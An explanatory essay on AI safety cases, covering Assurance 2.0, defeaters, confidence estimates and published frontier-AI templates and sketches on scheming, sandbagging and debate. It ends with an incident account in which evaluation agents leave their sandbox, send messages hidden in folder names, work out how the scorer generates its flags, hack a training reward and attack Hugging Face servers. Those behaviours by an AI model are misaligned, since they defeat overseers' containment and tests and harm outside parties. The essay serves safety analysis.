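    - A1, for S4. Two engineers searched for routes separately, and each found nearly all the routes that the other found.
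    - A2, for R3. The outside tester who found no way round the filter would probably have found one if it existed.
    - A3, for R4. The 3,000 tasks were a random sample of last year's tickets, and a named engineer checks each month that new tickets resemble them.

The top claim depends on the specification and robustness branches, and the assurance branch gives the director a reason to believe them.

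The labels also help the engineers see which claims to recheck when something changes. If the supplier replaces the model, they need to repeat the trial behind R4 and the tester's work on R3, since a more capable model may find a way round the filter that the old one missed, but they don't need to recheck S2. If the ticket system gets a new feature that shares comments with customers, they have to recheck S2 even if the agent hasn't changed. When the practices in Portugal join, A3 no longer holds for their tickets, but R1 does, because the filter doesn't depend on the language of a ticket.

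R4 matters less to the safety case than its 3,000 tasks might suggest. As at Sizewell B, a separate system backs up the software, so the firm can accept weaker evidence about the agent itself as long as R1 and R3 are true. If the tester found a way round the filter, R4 would become the main support for the rule about hosts, and a bound of ten violations a week would be far too weak.

The tree covers only one hazard. The bug that scrambles the appointments of 40 practices needs its own specification, robustness and assurance claims before the firm can call the agent safe enough to use. The engineers also have no evidence for A2 yet. The tester found no way round the filter, but they haven't planted any weaknesses to check whether she can find them.

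## Evaluating each claim and stating the remaining doubt

The director of the dental-software firm now has a tree of claims about the coding agent, with evidence for most of them. She still has to judge whether the argument is good enough to act on and record the remaining doubts. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed a method for this, Assurance 2.0, with systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants in mind. Other researchers have since tried it on a safety case for frontier AI.

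### Why tests need an argument behind them

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, begin with the limits of testing. A critical failure in an airliner's software should happen no more than about once in a billion hours. If engineers run a system for *n* hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, the chance of another *n* hours without a failure is only about 50%. Supporting the airliner figure would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than a century.

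Regulators can certify aircraft because engineers already have some confidence in the software before testing it. If they are 95% confident that it contains no critical fault, then after *n* failure-free hours they can expect about 10*n* more without a critical failure. Regulators can also approve a few aircraft for a few months at first, then extend the approval as experience accumulates. About 10,000 hours of testing might then be enough.

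The 95% has to come from the safety case, which explains how the engineers designed the software and dealt with its hazards. Anyone who judges the case too generously will also read too much into the tests.

### Restricted steps and side-claims

Most safety cases let an author connect claims in any way that seems persuasive. The original version of Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise, for example by putting a figure on "acceptably low".
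- **Substitution** replaces a claim with a related one that is easier to support.
- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, such as one for each hazard.
- **Calculation** works out one claim from others, such as a total failure rate from the rates of two components.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim at the bottom of the tree to a test report, a review or other evidence.

The author justifies each step in prose and usually adds a side-claim, which states what else must be true for the step to work. If the author splits a claim by hazard, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete and that the author has considered them in combination as well as singly. In the firm's tree, S1 to S3 each rule out one route by which records could leave, and S4 is the side-claim that there is no other route.

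S4 is logically one more premise, but *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) treats conditions like it separately because they are often the main source of remaining doubt.

The smaller claims and the side-claim must together entail the larger one. If they only strongly support it, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the step is fallacious or that a claim is missing. Evidence about the world rarely entails anything, so they accept that the premises, and therefore the conclusion, are only plausible. Their rule moves the uncertainty out of the step and into a written premise, where a reviewer can challenge it.

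### What a test measures and what it means

Assurance 2.0 uses two claims to introduce evidence. The measured claim describes the evidence, and the useful claim states what the author takes it to show. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the measured claim is that tests exercised an aircraft program to a specified degree. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, such as disabled debugging instructions, which a fault might cause to run. The side-claim is that the testers measured the code the computer runs, which may differ from the source code programmers write.

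For the coding agent, the measured claim is that the log of 3,000 tasks shows no attempt to contact an unlisted host. The useful claim is that the agent will rarely make such an attempt over the next six months, which a reader could reject even while accepting the log completely.

To measure how much the evidence adds to what people already believed, Bloomfield and Rushby compare how likely the evidence *E* is if the claim *C* is true with how likely it is if *C* is false:

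log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)]

Suppose the engineers are already 99% sure that the ticket system never e-mails internal comments. The supplier's brochure makes the same claim, but so would probably 90% of brochures for systems that did e-mail them. With logarithms to base 10, the brochure scores 0.05 and raises the engineers' confidence to 99.1%. An engineer then posts internal comments to an account that she controls, and no e-mail arrives. If a leaky system would pass this test one time in 20, the test scores 1.3 and raises the original 99% to 99.95%. The engineers could report being "over 99% sure" after either piece of evidence, even though the brochure barely changed their confidence.

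Barrett and colleagues observe that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how much weight is enough. Experts have to choose one for each system and supply the probabilities.

### Logic, probability, challenge and residual doubt

Reviewers assess a finished case in four ways, starting with its logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. Because Assurance 2.0 tightly restricts the steps an argument can use, software can check validity largely from the diagram's structure. Every part of the diagram must connect to a single top claim, and every branch must end in evidence, a declared assumption, a separate case or an accepted doubt.

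The firm's tree fails this check because A2, the claim that the outside tester would probably have found a way round the filter, has no evidence beneath it. The engineers plant ten weaknesses in a copy of the filter and the account settings, and the tester finds nine. That completes the branch, but because the sample is small, her true success rate could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence.

A valid argument is sound if its premises are also true. Nobody can be certain that they are, so Bloomfield and Rushby require "indefeasible" belief. Reviewers must have considered the objections so thoroughly that they expect no credible new information to change the decision. Engineers can also use this standard to decide when to stop work on the case. The standard is very demanding for a system whose developers keep discovering new behaviour.

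Reviewers do this before they estimate the probability that the top claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby call their methods for estimating it "fairly weak", and *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* recommends them mainly for judging the remaining doubts and for less critical systems, where a company may accept less confidence in return for less work.

Reviewers also look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the case. Any doubt they can neither refute nor remove becomes a residual doubt. Someone then has to assess how much harm it could lead to and how likely that harm is, and the developer may leave the doubt unresolved only if the risk is negligible. Reviewers consider the number of residual doubts too, because many small ones can add up to a large one.

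### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater can target a claim (rebutting), a piece of evidence (undermining) or an inference (undercutting). *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives these usual names. The firm's engineers find one of each kind.

**Rebutting.** S2 states that the ticket system never e-mails internal comments. A support engineer remembers that some customers receive a weekly summary of their tickets, and she thinks it includes every comment. If she is right, S2 is false.

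**Undermining.** R4 relies on the log of 3,000 tasks. The logging tool recorded connections the agent made itself, but it may have missed those made by programs the agent started. Nobody could rely on the log until someone had checked the tool, but S2 and the rest of the specification branch would be unaffected.

An **undercutting** doubt is about whether the evidence supports the conclusion, even when the evidence itself is accurate. For example, even if the log is accurate and the agent made no forbidden connection during the trial, the agent may have recognised that it was in a trial and could behave differently in real use.

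Until somebody resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. The doubt about the weekly summary therefore leaves the top claim unsupported, even though it doesn't affect the robustness branch. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with the doubts most likely to prove right, easiest to investigate and most important to the top claim. The doubt about the summary ranks first on all three. The support engineer opens a summary and finds internal comments, so the firm stops sending summaries.

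The engineers settle the doubt about logging in a day. They make a harmless test program contact an unlisted host, and the tool records the attempt. They keep the refuted doubt in the file for later reviewers. They can't refute the doubt about the trial. But as long as the filter works and the agent can't bypass it, R4 is only a backup, so they propose to accept this doubt as residual. If they later lose confidence in the filter, the risk from this doubt will no longer be negligible.

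### Recording a doubt so that others can use it

Gohar and colleagues found that teams record defeaters inconsistently, and that reviewers often can't see why somebody raised or dismissed one. A note that reads "summary e-mails, fixed", for example, would mean little to an engineer who joined the firm a year later. They designed their Defeater Cards for such a reader. A developer can also exploit inconsistent records by listing doubts that look serious and dismissing them without giving reasons.

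To decide what a card should contain, the researchers collected 46 papers on safety cases and on record-keeping in neighbouring fields, including AI. Two of them coded the papers independently and reconciled their results. The team distilled the findings into 16 criteria and arranged them under six questions. The firm's card for the weekly summary might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
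| What is the doubt, and how did it come to light? | The weekly summary may e-mail internal comments to customers. It came up in a review of S2. |
| Who raised it? | The support engineer who set up the ticket system |
| When? | Before release, with the current version of the ticket system |
| Where does it apply? | To customers who receive the summary |
| Why does it matter? | A comment could name another practice's patient, so S2 would be false. |
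| How did the firm deal with it? | It stopped the summaries and posts a test comment each month. Somebody could still switch them back on between tests. |

The last entry is the most useful to a later reviewer because it records how the repair could fail. The criteria also require the team to keep a record of the argument over each doubt, including objections the team rejected.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two examples, both physical machines controlled by software. They regard this as a first sign that the format is workable in different fields. Because they invented the format themselves, their trial can't show more than that.

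### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the director has a 5% doubt that the filter drops every connection to an unlisted host (R1), a 10% doubt that the agent can't get round it (R3) and a 20% doubt that the agent's text has no other route out (S4). The argument needs all three claims. If they are independent, the chance that all three are true is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684

so the chance that at least one is false is 31.6%.

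They may well not be independent, since the same people investigated all three. If no two of the claims can be false together, the doubts simply add up to 35%. At the other extreme, R1 and R3 might be false only in situations where S4 is false too, and the total is then 20%, the largest single doubt. Whatever the relationship between the claims,

largest doubt ≤ P(at least one is false) ≤ sum of the doubts

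where the upper limit can't exceed 100%. Barrett and colleagues write that the doubts sum exactly when they are independent, but that is a slip. The sum is exact only when at most one of the claims can be false.

The director can therefore state a range of 20% to 35%, or 31.6% if she is willing to defend the assumption that the doubts about the claims are independent. This is the chance that the argument contains a false premise, not the chance that records will leak, because a route might exist that the agent never uses. The formula that combined a claimed failure rate with the doubt about it was more pessimistic because it counted every failure of the argument as a failure of the agent.

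The calculation is more useful for deciding what to do next. If the claims are independent, removing all doubt about R1 would lower the total doubt only to 28%, while halving the doubt about S4 would lower it to 23%. The engineers should therefore spend their next week looking for routes, even if the director's figures are moderately wrong.

Barrett and colleagues advise telling decision-makers the chance that something goes wrong, because people tend to accept more risk when they hear the chance that it goes right. "There may be a one-in-three chance that part of this argument is false" is likely to prompt more questions than "we are about 70% confident".

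### Assurance 2.0 on a frontier AI case

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a template for arguing that a model can't mount serious cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the template relies on monitoring for them after release. The researchers filled in this part with invented details. Their claim was that the company would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It depended on three smaller claims:

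- monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day;
- staff revise the safety case within five days;
- the company takes the model offline within one day of finding that the top claim is false.

One side-claim was that each stage follows the last without delay. The evidence for each of the three claims also had a side-claim, so the fragment needed seven probabilities.

For illustration, the researchers assumed that the evidence justified 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the three claims. Multiplying these figures with those for the side-claims gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. Adding up the doubts instead gave a total above 100%, which left no confidence. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven elements would need about 99.3% confidence. The researchers doubt that experts could justify that figure for questions like whether executives would shut down a product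 at great cost to the company. A full safety case would have many more elements than this fragment, so each would need even higher confidence.

Both methods also give more thorough cases lower scores, because each additional claim adds some doubt. An author could raise the score by leaving out a side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby allowed assessors to correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues object that such corrections are subjective and make assessments hard to compare.

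The researchers also tried to make the individual probabilities less subjective by using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the experts, with roles such as economist and policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that events happened about as often as its probabilities implied. But cautious estimates can be well calibrated without being informative, and the panel's estimates were less extreme than the humans'. For example, if 40% of the events happened, someone who answered "40%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

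The panel then estimated how likely eight doubts about the cyber template were to prove right. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the doubt that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. It put the eighth, that models might scheme and get past fine-tuning, at 19%. Across ten runs, the standard deviation of each estimate was only four to seven percentage points.

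Barrett and colleagues value this consistency because it lets outsiders reproduce the figures, but it is weak evidence that the figures are right. Fifty copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. The model's knowledge cutoff was also October 2023, before OpenAI and Apollo Research studied scheming. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

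They also had difficulty with residual doubts. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk that monitoring will miss a new kind of attack. But the developer is monitoring because nobody can describe these attacks in advance, so nobody can say with much confidence how harmful a missed one would be. The researchers suggest arguing instead that society or the company could recover from an attack, which would need its own evidence.

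Overall, they judge that the numbers are useful for comparing arguments and deciding where to work next, and that producing them can improve a case. They would not rely on the final figure as a measure of confidence.

### Whether to put numbers on confidence

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA had already examined a range of methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Barrett and colleagues quote their conclusion that these methods "require further validation before they should be recommended" for decisions about critical systems. They objected that the methods' inventors usually illustrated them with examples and seldom tested them in controlled experiments or against historical records, and that some of the methods could produce implausible results.

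Many practitioners share these doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 of them. Barrett and colleagues counted 13 with a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one with a positive opinion. The one with a positive opinion had used Bayesian networks, which represent how claims depend on one another, and had found that experts could supply useful estimates. The interviews also raised the problem of "confidence in confidence": an analyst who calculates 95% confidence must still ask how far to trust the calculation.

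The argument for stating doubt in numbers is that words can be more misleading. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. They also use the *Challenger* disaster to show that numbers can mislead. Engineers were seriously worried about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

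Bloomfield and Rushby once expected their method to escape Graydon and Holloway's criticism, because it was conservative and applied only to arguments that reviewers had already found sound. In the 2025 report, they no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use. Both methods give very low confidence in the top claim and take little account of how the argument works.

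Their replacement treats smaller claims according to how they support the larger one. Suppose the engineers test the filter and also inspect its code, and either check would be enough if it were reliable. If each has a 10% chance of being mistaken and the mistakes are independent, the chance that both are mistaken is 1%. If both checks share a blind spot, that chance could be as high as 10%. Multiplying the two confidences, as though the argument needed both checks, would put the doubt at 19%, so adding the second check would appear to weaken the argument.

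Bloomfield and Rushby say that the new method withstands Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. If it does, that answers the complaint about implausible results but not the one about validation, because a method can avoid every known implausible result and still assign 95% confidence to arguments that are right only 70% of the time.

The firm could validate its own estimates on a small scale, because many of its lower-level claims are easy to check later, such as whether the ticket system sent an internal comment to a customer. If the engineers record a 5% doubt about each of 100 such claims, roughly five should turn out false. If 20 did, the engineers were badly overconfident. A developer can't do this for a claim that its model will not cause a catastrophe, since there would be too few cases to count and even one failure might be intolerable. Until better evidence exists, numbers are safest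 for comparing doubts, with the range and the assumptions stated beside them. Bloomfield and Rushby also put logic and challenge first and use probability as an additional tool.

### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who wrote *Safeware*, raises the more basic objection that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She proposes that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. The Nimrod safety case illustrates her concern, because the people who prepared it already believed that the aircraft was safe.

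Supporters of Assurance 2.0 largely accept the diagnosis of confirmation bias. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, makes combating this bias one of its main aims. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, acknowledge that people who check ordinary safety cases are also prone to it. They propose keeping the positive argument and adding a systematic search for reasons to reject it.

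Barrett and colleagues want different people to write a safety case and to review it. The writers first hold sessions to look for faults in their own work, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not help write it and outsiders then look for further faults. The writers revise the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues compare this process to a trial, where the biases of the defence and prosecution roughly cancel out.

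The courtroom comparison is helpful, but opposite biases will cancel only if the challengers have comparable skill, time and access. An AI developer often chooses its reviewers and decides which documents they may read, which a defendant can't do with a prosecutor. Some practitioners also judge confidence from ratios of elements in the argument, including its defeaters. A developer could improve such a ratio, and make a weak challenge look impressive, by inventing 20 easy doubts and refuting them all.

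The evidence that adversarial review works is mostly anecdotal. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile-defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved partly credited the reviewers' mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. This is encouraging, but one example doesn't show how often such reviews miss a fault. Greenwell and colleagues had only planned their trials of human reviewers. *CoDefeater* (2024) investigates in two case studies how well language models find defeaters, not whether people review better when their task is to attack the argument.

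Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of reviewers the same flawed case and asking one group to check it and the other to break it. Without results from such a test, the defeater-based reply is plausible but unproven. Leveson's objection is very strong against a case that a developer's own team writes and approves, but weaker against one that independent people with full access and the power to stop the release have tried to break.

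### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A safety case can pass all these checks and still go to a director who doesn't understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) argues that this is becoming more likely. A good safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system, because they couldn't have written it otherwise. Now a language model can generate a coherent case, and people under pressure to release a product may have little time to study it.

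The researchers propose two documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, sets out why the available understanding is sufficient. It shows that the argument is coherent and rests on facts, and explains any conflict with what outside experts believe. It also lists the argument's "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are strictly false but true enough for the decision. For example, the dental firm treats its 3,000 tasks as independent, but one faulty release may produce 50 nearly identical tickets, so the tasks contain less variety than their number suggests. The engineers would have to explain why this doesn't matter or weaken their claim.

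The second document, a Personal Understanding Statement, is a small safety case about the decision-maker. In it, she claims to understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why she framed the decision as she did, each well enough to decide. She has to show that she can explain each one, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. An examiner might ask the firm's director which claims she would stop relying on if the supplier replaced the model overnight. She shows that she understands how the argument works if she names R3 and R4 and keeps S2, but not if she can only repeat that the agent passed 3,000 tasks.

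The researchers worked through two scenarios. In one, a fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people, and the danger is that the agent might scheme. The other is the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they chose because the uncertainty and the stakes are extreme. They report that the work led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument.

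However, the trial was limited. The people who developed the method also applied it, and they didn't try their tests for decision-makers on any decision-makers, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish a director who understands a case from one whose staff have coached her. The method also adds work to a process that the researchers describe as short of time.

The most immediately useful part may be the personal statement's list of what the decision-maker does not understand and whether it matters. The firm's director writes that neither she nor the engineers know why the agent avoids unlisted hosts. She judges this tolerable as long as the filter works and the agent can't get round it. Next to the entry, she names the engineers who must tell her if either condition changes.

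## What published frontier AI safety cases claim

Unlike the dental firm's case, which covers one agent doing one job, most of the safety cases that researchers have published for frontier AI are not about any particular model. Some are templates, which lay out an argument for a developer to fill in, and others are sketches, which outline an argument that may depend on unfinished research. Neither kind asserts that a real system is safe. AI companies have also published documents about their own models and training, but none of these is a full safety case.

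### A template for arguing that a model is too weak

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer could argue that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because the model could not do serious damage even without safeguards (an inability argument). They leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they state the limit in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one.

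The template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer writes "risk models", each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses tasks to stand in for the attack, such as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system and retrieves a hidden string. The developer must show that the model can't raise a non-expert's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

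The specification claim is that a model below this level poses no unacceptable risk from conventional attacks. Experts and experiments with people of different skill levels can support this claim, but Goemans and colleagues point out that volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation, and that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model does badly. The developer has to test at least the "easiest" attacks, on the assumption that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This assumption is plausible for people, who usually learn simple skills first, but weaker for a language model, which may fail at something a beginner can do and succeed at something that takes an expert days.

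The robustness claim is that the model stays below the threshold in every relevant setup, such as a chat with a person or an agent with tools. Most of the assurance effort goes into showing that the tests measured the model's real ability. Testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have been sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). Fine-tuning the model on the tasks gives some evidence against both. But a state might have better training data than the testers, and so elicit abilities that they missed.

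Goemans and colleagues label some claims as assumptions and give no evidence for them. One is that too little effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. They also treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work add probabilities. Barrett and colleagues did this for part of the template.

### A sketch about scheming

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches an argument that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals. A developer could argue that the model cannot scheme, that it cannot do serious harm by scheming, or that control measures would stop it. Evidence that the model shares its developers' aims could further support the case.

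The first argument needs a specification claim about which abilities scheming requires. A developer might say that, to scheme, a model must understand its own situation and plan around its overseers. The robustness claim is that the model lacks those abilities wherever people will use it, and tests can support this claim for a weak model.

Assurance is the difficult part, because a model that can scheme might hide this ability. The second argument has the same problem if the model deliberately fails tests of its ability to do harm. Balesni and colleagues conceded that developers had not yet confidently satisfied many of the assumptions. Later evidence that models recognise tests makes those assumptions harder to satisfy.

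### Training a model to be honest through debate

Once a model is clearly capable of sabotage, its developer can't use an inability argument. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent could sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The top claim is that it will not. The sketch rests on four claims:

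1. The agent has become good at a debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The deployment setting can tolerate some errors.

The second claim is about the training objective, the first is about what training achieves, and the last two are about deployment.

**The training objective.** In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers before a human judge, and training rewards the copy that wins. Suppose the question is whether a 10,000-line program contains a certain kind of bug, and the judge can't read all of it. If one copy says the program is clean, the other can point to a bug on line 4,217, and the judge has to check only that line. Lying is therefore a poor strategy against an equally able opponent who is rewarded for exposing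 the lie. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can solve only fairly easy problems (those in the class P) can get correct answers to much harder ones (those in PSPACE).

Real judges make mistakes. Random mistakes do limited damage because they favour neither side for long. But if judges are consistently wrong about a topic, the game rewards the wrong answer and the model learns to give it.

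A second problem, which researchers call an obfuscated argument, arises even with careful judges. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into 200 steps, including one wrong step that neither debater can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can't say where the argument fails. Any step the judge picks at random is almost certainly sound, so the dishonest debater may win.

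Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a fix in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One copy of the model breaks the claim into steps and the other gives a probability for each, so the second copy can express doubt without locating the error. Their proof that the debate rewards honesty requires arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Someone would still have to show that the questions an AI researcher works on have such arguments.

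A good objective is no use if the model never learns to do well at it. Training strengthens only the strategies that the model tries, so if it never tries to expose a certain kind of lie, the reward can't teach it to do so. A scheming model might deliberately avoid some strategies to keep training from changing it, which researchers call exploration hacking. The sketch therefore requires "exploration guarantees", or reasons to believe that the model has tried enough strategies during training. It treats how to get these guarantees as a research problem.

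A high win rate would not be enough, because two debaters that start as copies of one model could share a blind spot, as KataGo probably did with the copies it trained against. For example, if both overlooked a kind of statistical error, neither would ever lose a debate over it.

An agent that was honest in training may be dishonest on some tasks in deployment. In the sketch, the company therefore keeps training the agent while it works. It samples the agent's answers, holds debates about them and trains the agent on the results.

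Suppose the agent gives 10,000 answers a week and the company debates a random 200 of them. If the agent starts lying in 1% of its answers, the sample has an 87% chance of containing at least one lie, and a week or two of debates should begin to correct the habit. If the agent lies only once, in the answer that matters most, the sample has only a 2% chance of including that lie. Continued training can therefore correct habitual lying but offers little protection against isolated lies. It also fails if the agent can tell which answers the company will debate, or if the debates no longer expose lies about the new tasks.

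The fourth claim, tolerance of errors, has to cover those isolated acts. If a single false answer can do little harm, the agent has to lie often to do serious harm, and training has a chance to correct frequent lies.

Even if training keeps false answers to 1%, the agent gives 100 of them a week. Honest mistakes would probably be scattered over many projects, but an agent trying to sabotage one project could put all 100 there. The company therefore has to show that its research could withstand the 100 most damaging errors, which is much harder than showing this for 100 random ones. It might do so by requiring several separate experiments before anyone acts on a conclusion. It could not make this argument if the decision whether to release a dangerous model depended on one answer from the agent.

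The second and fourth claims, that the game rewards honesty and that mostly honest behaviour is enough, support the specification claim. The first and third support the robustness claim. The sketch offers much less support for the assurance claim, because nobody has yet produced most of the evidence. Even if a developer had 90% confidence in each of the four claims, the chance that at least one was false could still be from 10% to 40%.

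Separating the two claims helps in planning research. A solution to obfuscated arguments would strengthen the second claim but not the first, so a laboratory that had one would still need its exploration guarantee.

### What companies publish about their own models

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) covers a model already in use. Its top-level claim is that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions is very low but not negligible. The report considers several routes to harm, and argues that the model probably has no consistent harmful goals and that safeguards limit what it could do if it had them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion but not with every part of the argument.

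The specification claim is that the listed routes include the serious ones. Behavioural tests, monitoring and the model's limited abilities support the robustness claim, and the outside review gives some assurance. The tests are good evidence only if they represent real use, which is doubtful because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

A report like this also differs from a safety case in that it concludes that the risk is very low, not that it is acceptable, which would require someone to have decided what level of risk is acceptable. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's reports are supposed to be candid even when a model poses a real risk but adds little to the risk from competitors' models. A reader therefore needs to know whether a rating describes the risk the model poses or only the risk it adds. Under the same policy, Anthropic plans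 an overall risk report every three to six months and will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive outside review. thezvi concludes that the arrangement depends mainly on trust, because Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

OpenAI's guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, propose that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The implied top claim is that the risk of continuing the run is acceptable. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

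The safety cases call for three kinds of technical measure. For alignment training, the developer repairs flawed tasks, penalises models that hack their test environments and blocks the run if a model recognises tests more often than a set limit. For containment, the developer attacks its own sandbox, the closed environment in which the model runs, and every service the model could reach. For monitoring, the developer sets a deadline for answering urgent alerts, and the run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time.

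The guidelines also include checks on the safety case itself. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article in the Chinese financial press, someone writes a "dissent report" that looks for flaws in the case and separately assesses the risk. The training team must respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, the company must start a plan for pausing every affected run.

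These checks improve on a test report that only its authors have read. But a developer could carry out every measure on the list and still need to argue that together they make the risk acceptable. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought a company that fully implemented them would be far ahead of current practice.

| Document | Top claim | Specification | Robustness | Assurance | Mainly assumed |
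|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber inability (template), Goemans and colleagues | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if released | Risk models, stand-in tasks and thresholds | Low scores in several test setups | Thorough elicitation and independent review | There are no other important reasons for low scores |
| Scheming (sketch), Balesni and colleagues | The model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming | A list of abilities that scheming or harm requires | Tests for those abilities | Evidence that the model isn't hiding them | The tests bring out what the model can do |
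| Debate (sketch), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues | The research agent will not sabotage research | Winning debates requires honesty, and the setting tolerates errors | The agent learns the game and keeps training in use | Mostly left to future research | Adequate exploration, good judges and a cure for obfuscated arguments |
| Risk report on a real model, Anthropic | The risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low but not negligible | A list of routes to harm | Behavioural tests, limited abilities and monitoring | METR's review | The routes are nearly complete and the tests represent real use |
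| Training guidelines, OpenAI | Implied: continuing this run poses acceptable risk | Repaired tasks and graders | Containment and monitoring | Dissent report, vetoes and audits | The measures together make the risk acceptable |

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never meant to release. It used ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted.

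According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found one another through Artifactory and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of the agents reached the internet and found login credentials that people had accidentally exposed. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, running code on 41 of its production servers and downloading four private code repositories.

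OpenAI wanted to know whether an agent could exploit a given flaw, but the score depended on whether the agent produced the right flag. Within hours of setting up a message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce one without exploiting anything. They held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built that check. This counts against the specification claim, because the agents could have passed without the ability the test was supposed to measure.

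The task list made the problem worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received its reward.

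The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. In both accounts, the agents were seeking a pass that the designers didn't intend to give. METR also found that agents joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assigned task. Where a rule required them to stay within the task, breaking it also counts against the robustness claim.

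OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, and these two barriers failed for different reasons. On the main message board, agents wrote messages to one another in folder names, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. METR's understanding is that Artifactory, the shared package store, isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. The barrier between agents failed because its specification relied on the false domain assumption that a shared package store carries no messages. The dental firm had similarly assumed that its ticket system sent no e-mails.

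Agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. This was a robustness failure because the barrier did not work as specified against a capable attacker. Fixing the flaw would close that route, but agents could still use the folder names for messages.

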